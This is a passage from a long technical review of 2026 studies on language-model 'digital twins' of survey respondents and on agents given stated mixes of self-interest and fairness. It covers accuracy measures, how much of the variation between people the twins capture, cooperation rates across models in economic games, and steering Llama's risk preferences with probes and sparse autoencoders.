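Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and named five. They did this after seeing the results, as an exploratory analysis.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins stay too close to the bare model, which is given no information about the person. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full-record twin's answers were on average 0.175 away from the bare model's and 0.252 away from its own person's. In a study of attitudes to redistribution, almost every twin answered that its father had only finished high school. None of the 14 demographic questions covers a father's schooling, and the model seems to have filled the gap with the same guess.

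The comparison of distances is harsher than it looks, because even a twin that knows each person's usual answer can do badly on it. People's actual answers vary from day to day, and if this variation is larger than the differences between people, the twin will be closer to the average person than to the person it copies, at least by squared distance. That happens whenever the correlation between people's first and second answers is below 0.5, and in the Stanford economic games it was 0.44. Peng and colleagues give no retest figures for their new outcomes, so it is hard to say how many fall below 0.5.

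Stereotyping means relying on demographic facts at the expense of the rest of the record. Full-record twins were only 0.132 away from twins that knew just the 14 demographic facts, closer than they were to either the bare model or the person. In a study of hidden fees, for example, conservatives supported regulation somewhat less than liberals did, and the twins exaggerated the difference by making liberals too supportive. Some similarity between the two kinds of twin is expected, because the full record contains the same 14 facts and both run on the same model. The correlation rose, so where the full-record twins differed from the demographic ones, they must have moved partly in the right direction.

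The twins were also more accurate for some people than for others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from its person's demographics, and it predicted higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The researchers suspect that such people appear more often in the text that language models learn from. Twins may also be more accurate for moderates because a twin that answers near the middle of a scale misses by less when the person is near the middle too.

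Ideological bias was sharpest in the original data set, where about 45% of participants supported increased deportations but 74% of their twins opposed them. In the new studies, the twins were "pro-human" and "pro-technology", in the researchers' terms. They trusted other people more than the participants did, were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and minded hiring algorithms and targeted advertising less.

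In the Columbia studies, hyper-rationality means that twins know too much and reason too well. (The Stanford measure of the same name counts choices that earn the chooser more money.) If someone must guess repeatedly which of two events will happen, the best strategy is to name the more likely one every time, but many people mix their guesses. Only about 30% of participants chose the best strategy, while every twin did. Asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, even after a prompt designed to pull their estimates up or down. When offered a hypothetical vaccine that would halve their risk of death but could itself kill them, 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins.

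A sixth pattern, at least as important, is that the twins sometimes matched the published results of famous experiments when the people they copied did not. The researchers discuss it under hyper-rationality. Most people stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly for organ donation, the textbook case, and not at all for a newer example about green energy. The participants showed the opposite pattern. In another study, 1,003 people judged whether they would share true and false headlines. A published experiment had found that reminding people about accuracy makes them share more selectively. The reminder had this effect on the twins but not on the participants. Someone who checked a twin only against well-known findings could therefore wrongly conclude that it copied its person well.

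### Kinder opinions than their originals

None of the 19 studies is an economic game, so they can't show whether a twin would take more money than its person. But the twins did differ from the participants in what they said about money and other people. In the hiring study, twins cared more than participants about an employer's sustainability and work-life balance, and less about prestige and career development. Participants disliked donors who gave to both political parties, especially when the donors had selfish reasons, such as gaining access. The twins were more forgiving of these donors and sometimes approved of them. Correlations between the twins' and participants' answers were also lower on questions with a socially desirable answer, which the twins seemed more inclined to give.

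This differs from the Stanford public goods game, in which twins contributed less than the people they copied. The two results are compatible if both come from the base model, which expresses generous opinions and contributes about half in that game. One Columbia result seems less generous, since twins were more likely than people to say that they adjust their online behavior to influence what a platform recommends. But this seems to reflect knowledge of how recommendation systems work more than tough bargaining.

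The Columbia record includes each person's choices in the ultimatum, trust and dictator games. In the dictator game, participants gave away 39% on average. As at Stanford, researchers could predict people's choices in one game from their choices in the others, with about twice as many people. But everyone earned the same fixed total, so the splits were probably hypothetical.

### Changing the model

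Peng and colleagues tested whether a better base model would help, using GPT-5, DeepSeek, two versions of Google's Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers. None did significantly better than plain GPT-4.1. The best result came from setting GPT-4.1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. That raised the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752.

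Peng and colleagues also tested Centaur, which looks like a natural base for a twin. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Peng and colleagues ran Centaur and the original Llama, each with and without a summary of the person's record. Centaur was more accurate than Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. The summary improved the correlation for both Centaur and Llama.

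They suggest that the format hurt Centaur, which learned to answer one question at a time, and that the 19 studies were far from its training material. Another reason they give seems more basic. Centaur's training taught it how people in general choose in experiments, but not how to use a description of a person. Language models already know a fair amount about the average person but struggle to tell people apart, so more training on general human behavior was perhaps never going to help much.

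The researchers also estimated how well the survey records could predict people's answers. For the 106 outcomes with enough participants, they trained decision trees on some people's full records and answers to the question being tested, then predicted everyone else's answers. Even with 650 people in the training data, the correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the question, matched the correlation of trees trained on about 180 people, but only the accuracy of trees trained on about 75.

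The twins were therefore doing something useful, but the survey record is a rather weak guide to these outcomes, regardless of who or what makes the predictions. This suggests that a better model alone would probably not raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60, though a better method or more participants might get past 0.29.

### Using less of the record, more carefully

If most of a record is irrelevant to a given question, a twin might do better with the few answers that matter. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tried this on the 40 purchase questions. Each one names a product and a price and asks whether the person would buy it. Their method has three steps:

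1. A language model reads the purchase questions, without the answers, and proposes traits that might affect them.
2. For each trait, it collects the person's relevant survey answers. The researchers keep the trait only if adding this evidence improves predictions for a small group of 20 people and 20 products.
3. The model writes a rule in words for how the surviving traits should influence a purchase, and the researchers freeze it.

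Two of the six proposed traits remained: restraint in spending, which draws on four survey answers, and a taste for distinctive brands, which draws on three. These seven answers then replaced the entire record. On 30 new people and 20 new products, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted 57.3% of purchases correctly with the full record and 62.3% with the seven answers and the rule. Scored against the answers the same people gave when asked again, it got 55.8% and 62.6%. Larger models with the full record got about 59% to 61%.

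One participant, for example, strongly avoided mainstream brands and gave mixed signals about spending. The full-record twin predicted that this person would buy a $12.98 bag of Great Value chicken wings. The twin with the rule correctly predicted that they would not.

These numbers are small for a twin meant to shop on someone's behalf, given that a coin flip gets 50% and people agreed with their own earlier answers 85% of the time. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the same two traits plus facts about the products, and it scored 68.5%. When they shuffled the traits so that each person got someone else's, it scored 65.2%. About three points therefore came from knowing the individual, and the rest from knowing which products people buy at which prices. They report no such shuffle for the language model with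 the rule, so part of its gain of five to seven points may also come from these general buying patterns.

The approach also failed outside shopping. On the judgment experiments, the researchers tried nine traits with about 20 people, and none gave a detectable improvement over a model with no personal information, which already scored 68% to 70%. The samples and models differ, but this suggests that personal information contributed less to the original study's 71.7% than it first appeared.

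The evidence on shortening the record is mixed. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored nearly four points lower on the held-out tasks when given a summary, but in the 19 new studies a summary one-tenth the length of the full record did just as well. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), also from the University of Chicago, starts from the idea that organization matters as well as length. It sorts a person's answers into profiles of their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. For Ann, these might contain her job, her habit of comparing three prices before buying, and her dislike of feeling mean. The design then separates four possible sources of any gain over the raw transcript: the shortening, the three-part division, how freely the model may infer things about the person, and the choice of profiles. The split between habits and values would be useful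 for a delegate, which may need to pursue Ann's values without copying her every habit.

### How many people a twin can replace

Researchers can use twins to reduce the number of people they need to survey. A common statistical method is to survey some of the people and everyone's twins, then use the people with both sets of answers to correct the twins' errors. With plenty of twins, the number of people needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of up to *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. A correlation of 0.20 would cut a survey of 1,000 people to 960 at most. A correlation of 0.555, which the Columbia twins reached on the question about lacking control, would cut the number by up to 31%. Twins that are accurate only because they predict the average answer don't reduce the number of people needed.

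*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) uses the released Twin-2K predictions to test whether the twins' good predictive scores mean that researchers need less human data. It also tests six models on data where party identity is directly relevant to the answers, which should favor twins. This second test includes a harder case, in which researchers correct the twins on one group of people and then use them for another. Someone who builds a delegate has a similar problem, since they can check it on past decisions but must then trust it on new ones.

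### Why Stanford found more individuality

In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues responded to the criticism that twins don't capture enough of what makes each person different. They compared each twin's survey answers with those of its own person and those of a generic answerer. Twins given only demographic facts matched the generic answerer 75% of the time and their own person 61% of the time, the same pattern as in the Columbia studies. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched the generic answerer 64% of the time and their own person 73% of the time. These richer twins also agreed with their person more than with a demographic stereotype. The 64% match isn't a sign of failure, because real people often give the common answer and a perfect copy would too.

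The results most likely disagree because the twins' data differed in how closely it matched the researchers' questions. The Stanford twins predicted answers to the General Social Survey from other answers to the same survey and from an interview that often dealt with the same topics. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about digital certificates for handbags from personality scales and logic puzzles. Results within each group fit this explanation. At Stanford, the same rich data did not improve predictions in the economic games, which the interviews hardly covered. At Columbia, the record, which includes long questionnaires on anxiety, depression and neuroticism, helped a great deal on the question about lacking control.

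The baselines also differ. Stanford's demographic twins were given five facts about a person and Columbia's were given 14, including religion, church attendance, income and marital status. A stronger baseline leaves less for the personal data to add, which probably explains part of the difference in how much each group gained over demographics. It can't explain the whole gap, since the Columbia twins with the full record still gave answers closer to the bare model's than to those of the people they copied.

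The scoring method could also affect how individual the same twins look. Columbia measures the distance between a twin's answer and the person's, so a hedged answer near the middle of a rating scale is never very wrong and scores well. Stanford's exact matching gives no credit for a near miss.

The interviews themselves are probably not the reason, since the Stanford twins built from survey answers alone did just as well on the survey.

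Claude Opus 5.5 improved the Stanford twins' survey answers but not their choices in the economic games. The Columbia comparison doesn't include Opus 5.5, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro brought no improvement there. A better model seems to make better use of a person's record when the record is relevant to the question. Because the Columbia data are public, anyone can check this by rerunning the 19 studies with Opus 5.5 and scoring the answers both ways.

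## Twins built from existing records and from a person's writing

The Stanford and Columbia groups paid people to answer questions in order to build twins of them. Most organizations that want twins will instead use data they already hold, such as old surveys, purchase histories and product reviews. Someone who wants a twin of one particular person may have little except that person's writing. Two research groups tested twins of these kinds in 2026, and a third worked out how much of the variation between people such twins capture.

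### A German household panel

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people living in Germany since 1984 and was not designed for making twins. For 2023 it holds 949 usable answers per person on subjects such as work, income, schooling, migration, housing and health. The researchers picked 500 people at random and randomly set aside 183 questions to test the twins. Each twin got 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers.

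The data license ruled out closed commercial models, and many companies may face the same restriction with their own records. The researchers therefore ran three open models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, on a single graphics card.

The models received each person's record either as a raw list of questions and answers or as a prose summary about a third as long. The summaries lost detail. For example, one woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest option, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but her summary said only that she does not react annoyed. Raw answers produced higher accuracy than summaries did, by 6.2 points for Gemma and 7.2 for Ministral but only 0.8 for Qwen. The correlation across people hardly changed for any model. The summaries apparently preserved who was more irritable than whom, but not exactly how irritable each person was.

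The table shows the two stronger models when they read the raw answers and wrote out their reasoning before replying.

| Answers added to the demographic facts | Qwen 3 accuracy | Qwen 3 correlation | Gemma 4 accuracy | Gemma 4 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 0.30 | 74.8% | 0.36 |
| 182 | 70.7% | 0.36 | 70.5% | 0.34 |
| 364 | 73.5% | 0.47 | 75.5% | 0.45 |
| 546 | 75.3% | 0.57 | 77.2% | 0.54 |
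| 728 | 76.7% | 0.59 | 78.8% | 0.50 |

Using the full record instead of demographic facts alone raised accuracy by only four or five points, but it nearly doubled Qwen's correlation. The Columbia twins had reached a correlation of 0.20 in their new studies.

Kinzinger and Hartmann expected some answers to be more useful than others, so they started with the questions that divided people most evenly. Adding questions in random order worked just as well. They didn't try choosing the answers most relevant to each test question, which is closer to what Deng and colleagues did with purchases.

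The gains were largest on questions that a model can't guess without knowing the person. The researchers ranked the test questions by how well Qwen answered them with no personal information, then compared twins given only demographic facts with twins given the full record. The full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions, 6.1 on the middle third and 2.2 on the easiest third. This partly follows from the ranking, since the twins already scored about 88% on the easiest questions with demographic facts alone, which left less room to improve.

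Their baseline was a model that knew nothing about the person, which scored 65% to 66%. They did not compare the twins with the average human answer, which can be harder to beat, but the squared-error formula from the Columbia discussion gives a rough estimate. Qwen's answers varied about as widely as people's did. With the full record, its correlation was 0.59, so if its averages were right, its squared error would be 2 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.82, compared with 1 for giving everyone the average answer. With demographic facts alone, it would be 1.40. The twins were therefore probably more accurate than the average answer when given the full record, but probably not when given only demographic facts.

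Kinzinger and Hartmann think their correlation is much higher than Columbia's because the panel holds more individual information per question. The topics probably matter at least as much. Only about 7 of the 183 test questions concern attitudes, values or personality, while 41 are about migration and integration, 30 about housing and household equipment, and 22 about income, taxes and social security. Because the questions were split at random, the record also includes questions closely related to many of the test questions. A model that knows someone's job, hours and schooling can guess their pay well, but this doesn't show that it could guess how they would treat a stranger.

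Twins built from records of people's behavior instead of their survey answers still seem too alike. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a 2026 paper, compares the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers with those of simulated people based on real behavior, and the simulated people are less diverse.

### Facebook posts and personality

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tried to predict personality from the writing of 125 people who had taken a personality test through a Facebook app and shared their posts with researchers. Each person had at least 25 posts, totaling 867 words on average. The models were GPT-4 and three small open ones (versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral), all old by 2026 standards.

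A model read a person's posts and then answered a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The researchers averaged the 12 answers for each Big Five trait to get a score from 1 to 5, then compared it with the person's real score.

GPT-4's openness scores were off by 0.50 points on average when it saw people's posts and by 0.58 when it saw none. Gemma and Llama were off by 0.47 without any posts. Scores drawn at random from a large population sample were off by 0.68, but beating them seems to be weak evidence that GPT-4 learned about these people, since all three models did so without seeing any posts.

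A random draw is also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, while guessing the average score for everyone misses by about 0.80. Openness scores in this sample had a standard deviation of 0.62, so the expected errors are about 0.70 and 0.49. GPT-4 with the posts did about as well as guessing the average score for all 125 people.

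GPT-4's error varied widely with people's real openness scores. For the quarter with the lowest openness, it was off by about 1.1 points, which is worse than the random draws for the same people. It was off by about 0.4 for the middle half and about 0.2 for the top quarter. We would see this pattern if GPT-4 rated nearly everyone as very open. The median person in the sample scored 4.25, so a high guess was usually close and was badly wrong only for the least open people.

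Some pull toward the middle is unavoidable in a twin's predictions, because an unusually low questionnaire score is partly chance and a good predictor should allow for that. The average error can't show whether a twin is making this sensible adjustment or ignoring the individual. A correlation would have helped, but Di Cursi and colleagues left it out because they thought error was more informative on a short scale where scores cluster together.

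They also tested the models without the posts, giving them only the person's five true scores and asking them to answer the 60 questions to match. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, even when the scores were very high or very low, and less clearly for the other three traits. The open models stayed close to typical answers for very high scores, very low scores, or both. So extracting personality from text is only part of the problem, because some models can't reliably act on a personality description even when it is correct. Anyone who writes "I am very introverted" in a personal agent's soul.md file is relying on the model to act on that description. Newer models may well be better at this, but the study didn't include any.

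More text didn't reliably help either. When the researchers fed in the longest sets of posts piece by piece, the errors rose, fell or stayed flat depending on the person and the trait. GPT-4 was the steadiest, while Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words.

### How much of the difference between people a twin captures

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, collected no new answers. They rescored simulated people from four existing data sets with a measure that gives no credit for knowing what people usually say. It has three steps:

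1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 100.
2. For each question, subtract the average human answer from both the person's answer and the twin's.
3. Correlate the two sets of differences over all people and questions, and square the result.

Suppose the average answer to a question is 60, Ann answers 80 and her twin answers 65. Ann is 20 above the average and her twin is 5 above it, so the twin is right about the direction.

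In an earlier version of the paper, the twins' share of this variation was 3.05%, against a ceiling of 53.6% from human retests. The current revision uses the best-performing version of the Columbia twins, whose share is 4.44%, against a ceiling of 61.2%. Across the four data sets, the share ranges from 1.8% to 10.8%.

| Data | Model | People | Twins' accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation explained |
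|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's new studies | GPT-4.1 | 1,728 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 2,057 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Four attitude questions from American election surveys | GPT-3 | 4,256 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 55,751 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

(The accuracy figures in the second and fourth rows cover somewhat more questions than the last column does.)

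The paper covers more than 400,000 people, nearly all from a collection of 210 experiments. But its main score for that collection comes from the 55,751 people in the last row, who took part in experiments the model was not trained on.

In every row, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the twin. On the original Twin-2K-500 test, the average answer reached 92.6% of people's own retest accuracy, and the twins reached 89.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, which nobody has when a question is new. But it shows that a method can reach a normalized accuracy of 0.89 without using any information about the individual.

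Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of people. Of the 52 that favored the idea and ran tests, six scored predictions person by person over several answers, and none of the six reported the average answer as a baseline. One is the 2024 version of the Stanford study. The 2026 revision adds a most-common-answer baseline, and the interview twins beat that baseline by ten points.

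The 61.2% estimates how much of the variation is stable, and therefore the most that any predictor could explain. It comes from 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, on which their differences from the average correlated at 0.612 between the two occasions. To score a person's earlier answers on the measure used for the twins, that correlation has to be squared, which gives 37%. The fair comparison between the twins and a human retest is therefore 5.3% to 37%, which is still a sevenfold gap.

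Most of the stable variation in people's answers depends on the particular question. Some people tend to answer a little above or below average on everything, and differences of this kind make up 6.4% of the total variation. Differences that depend on the question, such as being far above average on one and below it on another, make up 54.8%. The remaining 38.8% is noise. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the question-specific part.

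Fine-tuning can hide this weakness. One version of the model in the last row of the table explained 7.6% of the variation in the 170 experiments used to train it, but 0.7% in the 40 left out of its training. GPT-4o mini, without fine-tuning, explained 1.5% and 1.8%. A company that fine-tunes a model on its past customer surveys should therefore keep some whole surveys out of the training data and test the twins on those.

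### Which personal data helped

For the Columbia twins, results on the new measure are consistent with the low correlations that Peng and colleagues found. The model explained 0.10% of the variation between people when it had no personal information, 2.19% when it had demographic facts and 4.44% when it had the full record. The small gain is not due to chance, because when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the twins' answers to other participants 10,000 times, the share of variation explained never rose above 0.04%.

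A ridge regression (another standard statistical method) that also learned from other people's answers did somewhat better, as the Columbia group's decision trees had, explaining 9.0% from the same records. How closely the record matches the question seems to matter here too. In Twin-2K-500, where the demographic facts in the records include political ones, the twins did far better on ten questions about the person's own support for policies than on the other questions.

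The German panel fits this explanation. Judging by its squared correlations, Qwen explained roughly 9% of the variation when given demographic facts and 35% when given the full record, mostly on factual questions that had related answers in the record. With the Facebook posts, GPT-4's clearest gain was on agreeableness, where its error fell from 0.69 to 0.60 points. There is no good evidence that more posts would have increased this gain.

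The person's own earlier answer to the same question was by far the most useful data. It recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific variation, compared with 10% for the twin. Such an answer will often be missing, but a delegate that repeatedly makes the same sort of decision is more likely to have something close to it. If it books Ann's flights, a list of the flights she chose before, with their prices and the alternatives she turned down, would probably be more useful than a long questionnaire about her personality.

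## Agents given a stated mix of self-interest and fairness

The Stanford interviews barely touched on how people divide money, so the twins' choices about it were guesses. A designer can avoid this by specifying amounts of self-interest and concern for fairness in the prompt. Manning and Horton tried this with GPT-4o. Their 1,500-game test was about how people reason about an opponent, but an appendix applies the method to sharing.

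They argue that a prompt should name a motive rather than a behavior, for the same reason that copying Ann's goal is more useful than copying her $7. If people in a $20 dictator game give away between $6 and $9, telling an agent to pick random numbers from 6 to 9 reproduces this perfectly but makes no sense in a $5 game. "You are self-interested but fair" might work in both games, and perhaps in a public goods game too.

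### Writing the motives as weights

Manning and Horton took three motives from Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002): self-interest, a wish for a large total payoff (which economists call efficiency) and a dislike of inequality. In that study, 467 people made 1,697 decisions in 29 small games, many of which offered a choice between two fixed ways of splitting money.

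A utility function gives each outcome a score, and the chooser takes the outcome with the highest score. The three motives fit into one function:

U = *s* × own + *t* × (own + other) − *f* × |own − other|

Here *s* is the weight on the chooser's own money, *t* is the weight on the total, and *f* is how much the chooser dislikes a gap in either direction.

Suppose Ann can take $400 and leave $600 for a stranger, or take $700 and leave $300. If only *s* counts, she takes the $700. If only *t* counts, she doesn't care, because both splits add up to $1,000. If only *f* counts, she takes the $400, because the gap is $200 instead of $400. If she has a mixture with *s* set to 1, the first split scores 400 − 200*f* and the second 700 − 400*f*, leaving out the total because it is the same for both. Ann then takes the smaller amount only if *f* is above 1.5, which means she minds a dollar of inequality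 more than she likes $1.50 of her own.

Some choices reveal much more about a person than others. In Manning and Horton's printed example, the chooser gets either 600 or 300, so self-interest and fairness favor the same option. Only the third row below, taken from Charness and Rabin's games, identifies someone who cares about the total payoff.

| Ann's options (hers, the stranger's) | Self-interested | Total-maximizing | Inequality-averse |
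|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 600) or (700, 300) | 700 | Indifferent | 400 |
| (600, 400) or (300, 700) | 600 | Indifferent | 600 |
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | 400 | 375 | 400 |

Charness and Rabin's own function has one weight on the other person's money for when the chooser is ahead, ρ, and another for when she is behind, σ:

U = (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other, if she is ahead;

U = (1 − σ) × own + σ × other, if she is behind.

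The two versions are equivalent. Scaling the three weights so that *s* + 2*t* = 1 gives ρ = *t* + *f* and σ = *t* − *f*. Disliking inequality makes Ann more generous when she is ahead and less generous when she is behind. If both ρ and σ are negative, she is competitive and will pay to make the other person poorer. Charness and Rabin found that few participants gave up money to narrow a gap by lowering someone else's payoff.

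The weights also depend on how the other person has behaved. In some of the games, player A could take a fixed split or let player B choose between 400 each and 375 for B with 750 for A. When A's fixed split would have left B with nothing, 38% or 39% of B players gave up 25 to help A. When A had turned down a split of 550 each, only 7% did so in one session and 18% in another. Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal and add a term to the function that lowers both weights when A has misbehaved. An agent with a fixed mix of motives would not show this reaction unless the model produced it on its own.

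### Fitting three agents to human choices

Manning and Horton first had GPT-4o play six of the dictator games 1,000 times each with no further instructions. People split fairly evenly between the two options in all but one game, while GPT-4o strongly favored the second option in nearly every game. In the printed example, the second option is the generous one, where the chooser gives up 300 so that the other person gets 300 more. The share of people choosing an option differed from GPT-4o's share by 0.42 on average, where 1 is the largest possible gap.

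They then wrote a prompt that rates an agent from 1 to 10 on each of the three motives, where 10 on efficiency, for example, means that it strongly prioritizes the combined payoff. They looked for a group of three agents whose choices, taken together, matched the human shares. A search program tried 20 sets of ratings, using the results of earlier tries to pick later ones. The best set was:

- efficiency 7, self-interest 10, dislike of inequality 10;
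- efficiency 3, self-interest 1, dislike of inequality 3;
- efficiency 1, self-interest 10, dislike of inequality 2.

The third agent is a fairly ordinary selfish chooser. The first gives the top rating to both its own money and equality, and the prompt doesn't explain how to balance them, so the trade-off is left to GPT-4o. These ratings are therefore not weights in the formula's sense, and the agent's choice can't be calculated from them.

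The fitted group cut the error on the six games to 0.20. Because the researchers had chosen the group to reduce this error, they also tested it on games they had not used for fitting. For comparison, they ran the same search with irrelevant traits: how much the agent likes the television show *New Girl*, its passion for taxidermy and how well it swims. No combination of these came closer to the human choices in the original six games than plain GPT-4o did.

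The table shows the error in each test. The last column is the error from guessing that half of the people choose each option, calculated from the human results that Manning and Horton report.

| Test | Plain GPT-4o | Fitted agents | 50–50 guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games (used for fitting) | 0.42 | 0.20 | |
| 20 two-stage games, player A | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 20 two-stage games, player B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
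| Eight new three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 | |

The fitted agents did better than plain GPT-4o in every comparison. In the two-stage games, however, plain GPT-4o was an easy baseline to beat because it did worse than a coin flip. The fitted agents did clearly better than a coin flip as player B and only slightly better as player A.

The three-player games are the strictest test, because the researchers invented them and registered the agents' ratings before recruiting 494 people to play. In one game, the chooser could take $1.00 and leave $0.75 for each of two others, or take $0.50 and leave them $1.00 each. Plain GPT-4o again strongly favored the second, more generous option. Part of this could be a habit of picking whatever comes second, since both printed examples put the generous option there. The fitted agents reduced the error by about a fifth, while agents with irrelevant traits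 did no better than plain GPT-4o.

Manning and Horton say that human choices were fairly evenly split in all but one of these games, where everyone chose the same option. A 50–50 guess would be off by 0.50 in that game. It would still have been more accurate overall than the fitted agents if its average error in the other seven was below 0.16. The appendix therefore gives only modest evidence that stated motives predict how people will share in a new situation.

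The larger test on strategic games has the same weakness. It started from a game in which two players each request 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount, plus 20 more for requesting exactly one less than the other. Here the prompts described how many steps ahead an agent thinks. On new games drawn from a pool of 883,320, the fitted agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual moves as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as game-theoretic equilibria did. They assigned only 1.22 times as much as a guess that treats every move as equally likely, though neither plain GPT-4o nor the equilibria beat that guess.

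### The dispositions a model brings with it

A model relies on its training for whatever the prompt doesn't specify. The model behind the rebuilt Stanford twins had its own default behavior in the games, and GPT-4o gave away too much. Other models have different defaults.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The models behaved alike when a game mainly tested reasoning. In games where both players gain by making matching choices, all of them scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and they bid similarly in auctions. In games about cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, though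 these are not quite comparable to ten-round games.

Models that look alike on average behave differently in the last round, when defecting is safe because the other player can't retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round and then never cooperated in the tenth. Delegates using these two models would seem equally cooperative until the final deal.

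Cooperation rates also change between versions of one developer's models, and not in a consistent direction. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% cooperation to 56.8%. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4%. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. By the study's own rates, defection would nearly double, from about 50% to 94%. The 33 is how many times lower cooperation was in GPT-5 Nano than in GPT-4o Mini. A near doubling would still matter to a company using the model to deal with its suppliers.

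The comparison between large and small models is less reliable. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and only once per pairing. The 16 cheaper models also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on whom it plays. Affonso attributes the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's small models (about 39%) and its frontier models (69% to 72%) to their capability, but some of it may come from the difference in opponents.

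Cooperation in these games didn't carry over to bargaining. When models divided a sum by each naming the share they wanted, they demanded between 32% and 51%, regardless of how cooperative they were in the other games. A model's cooperativeness may therefore be a poor guide for someone choosing a gentle or tough negotiator.

### Changing the model from the inside

A user can adjust these defaults with instructions, as Manning and Horton did. With an open model, a researcher can also change the numbers the model computes internally while reading the question. Fan, Murugan and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026).

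In their lottery game, an agent chooses between a certain 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A risk-neutral agent switches to the gamble when the prize passes 100. Llama switched at around 125, which is mildly cautious, as people tend to be. A prompt describing the agent as risk-taking moved the switch to 20, where the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. "Barely risky" had no effect, but "slightly risky" lowered the switch to between 20 and 25, nearly as low as the risk-taking prompt did. Users choose between words like these when they describe their preferences in a soul.md file.

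Fan and colleagues used two tools to change the model's internal activity. The first, a sparse autoencoder, is a separate, smaller network that breaks this activity into thousands of features that people can label, such as one for attitudes toward risk. Turning up two risk features moderately shifted the switch to about 75 tokens, and turning them up more shifted it to between 65 and 70. The second tool, a probe, is a simple classifier that learns which pattern of internal activity goes with risky choices. By varying how hard they pushed the model's activity toward or away from that pattern, the researchers could place the switch anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of 2 tokens.

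The probe is precise, but it may not control an appetite for risk. It was trained on Llama's own choices at different prize sizes, and Llama gambled mainly when prizes were large, so the pattern it learned may partly represent the size of the prize. Steering Llama with this pattern would produce the same switching points either way, but the agent might behave quite differently in a decision without a stated prize.

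In the second game, the ultimatum game, Llama decided whether to accept an offered share of 100 tokens. By default it accepted offers above about 30. When a prompt described it as altruistic, it accepted 10. Prompting compared better with the internal methods here than in the first game. When the researchers included worked examples with reasoning and varied how many of the examples accepted the offer, the threshold moved gradually between about 10 and 40. The probe's targets ranged from 30 to 60.

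Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism, but a purely self-interested responder accepts it too. With *s* at 1 and *t* at 0, the formula says that a responder accepts an offer of *n* below 50 if

*n* − *f* × (100 − 2*n*) > 0.

A threshold of 30 corresponds to *f* = 0.75 and a threshold of 10 to *f* = 0.125. So the "altruistic" prompt may have made Llama more generous to the proposer or less averse to unfairness, and we can't tell which from acceptances alone. No value of *f* produces a threshold of 60, because a responder with that threshold would reject 55 tokens out of 100, an offer that gives it more than the proposer. At that point the probe was changing the threshold but not anything we would recognize as a sense of fairness.

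The difference matters to a principal. If Ann's delegate becomes "altruistic" in this way, it accepts 10 where it used to hold out for 30, which leaves Ann worse off.

### From a population's mix to one person's weights

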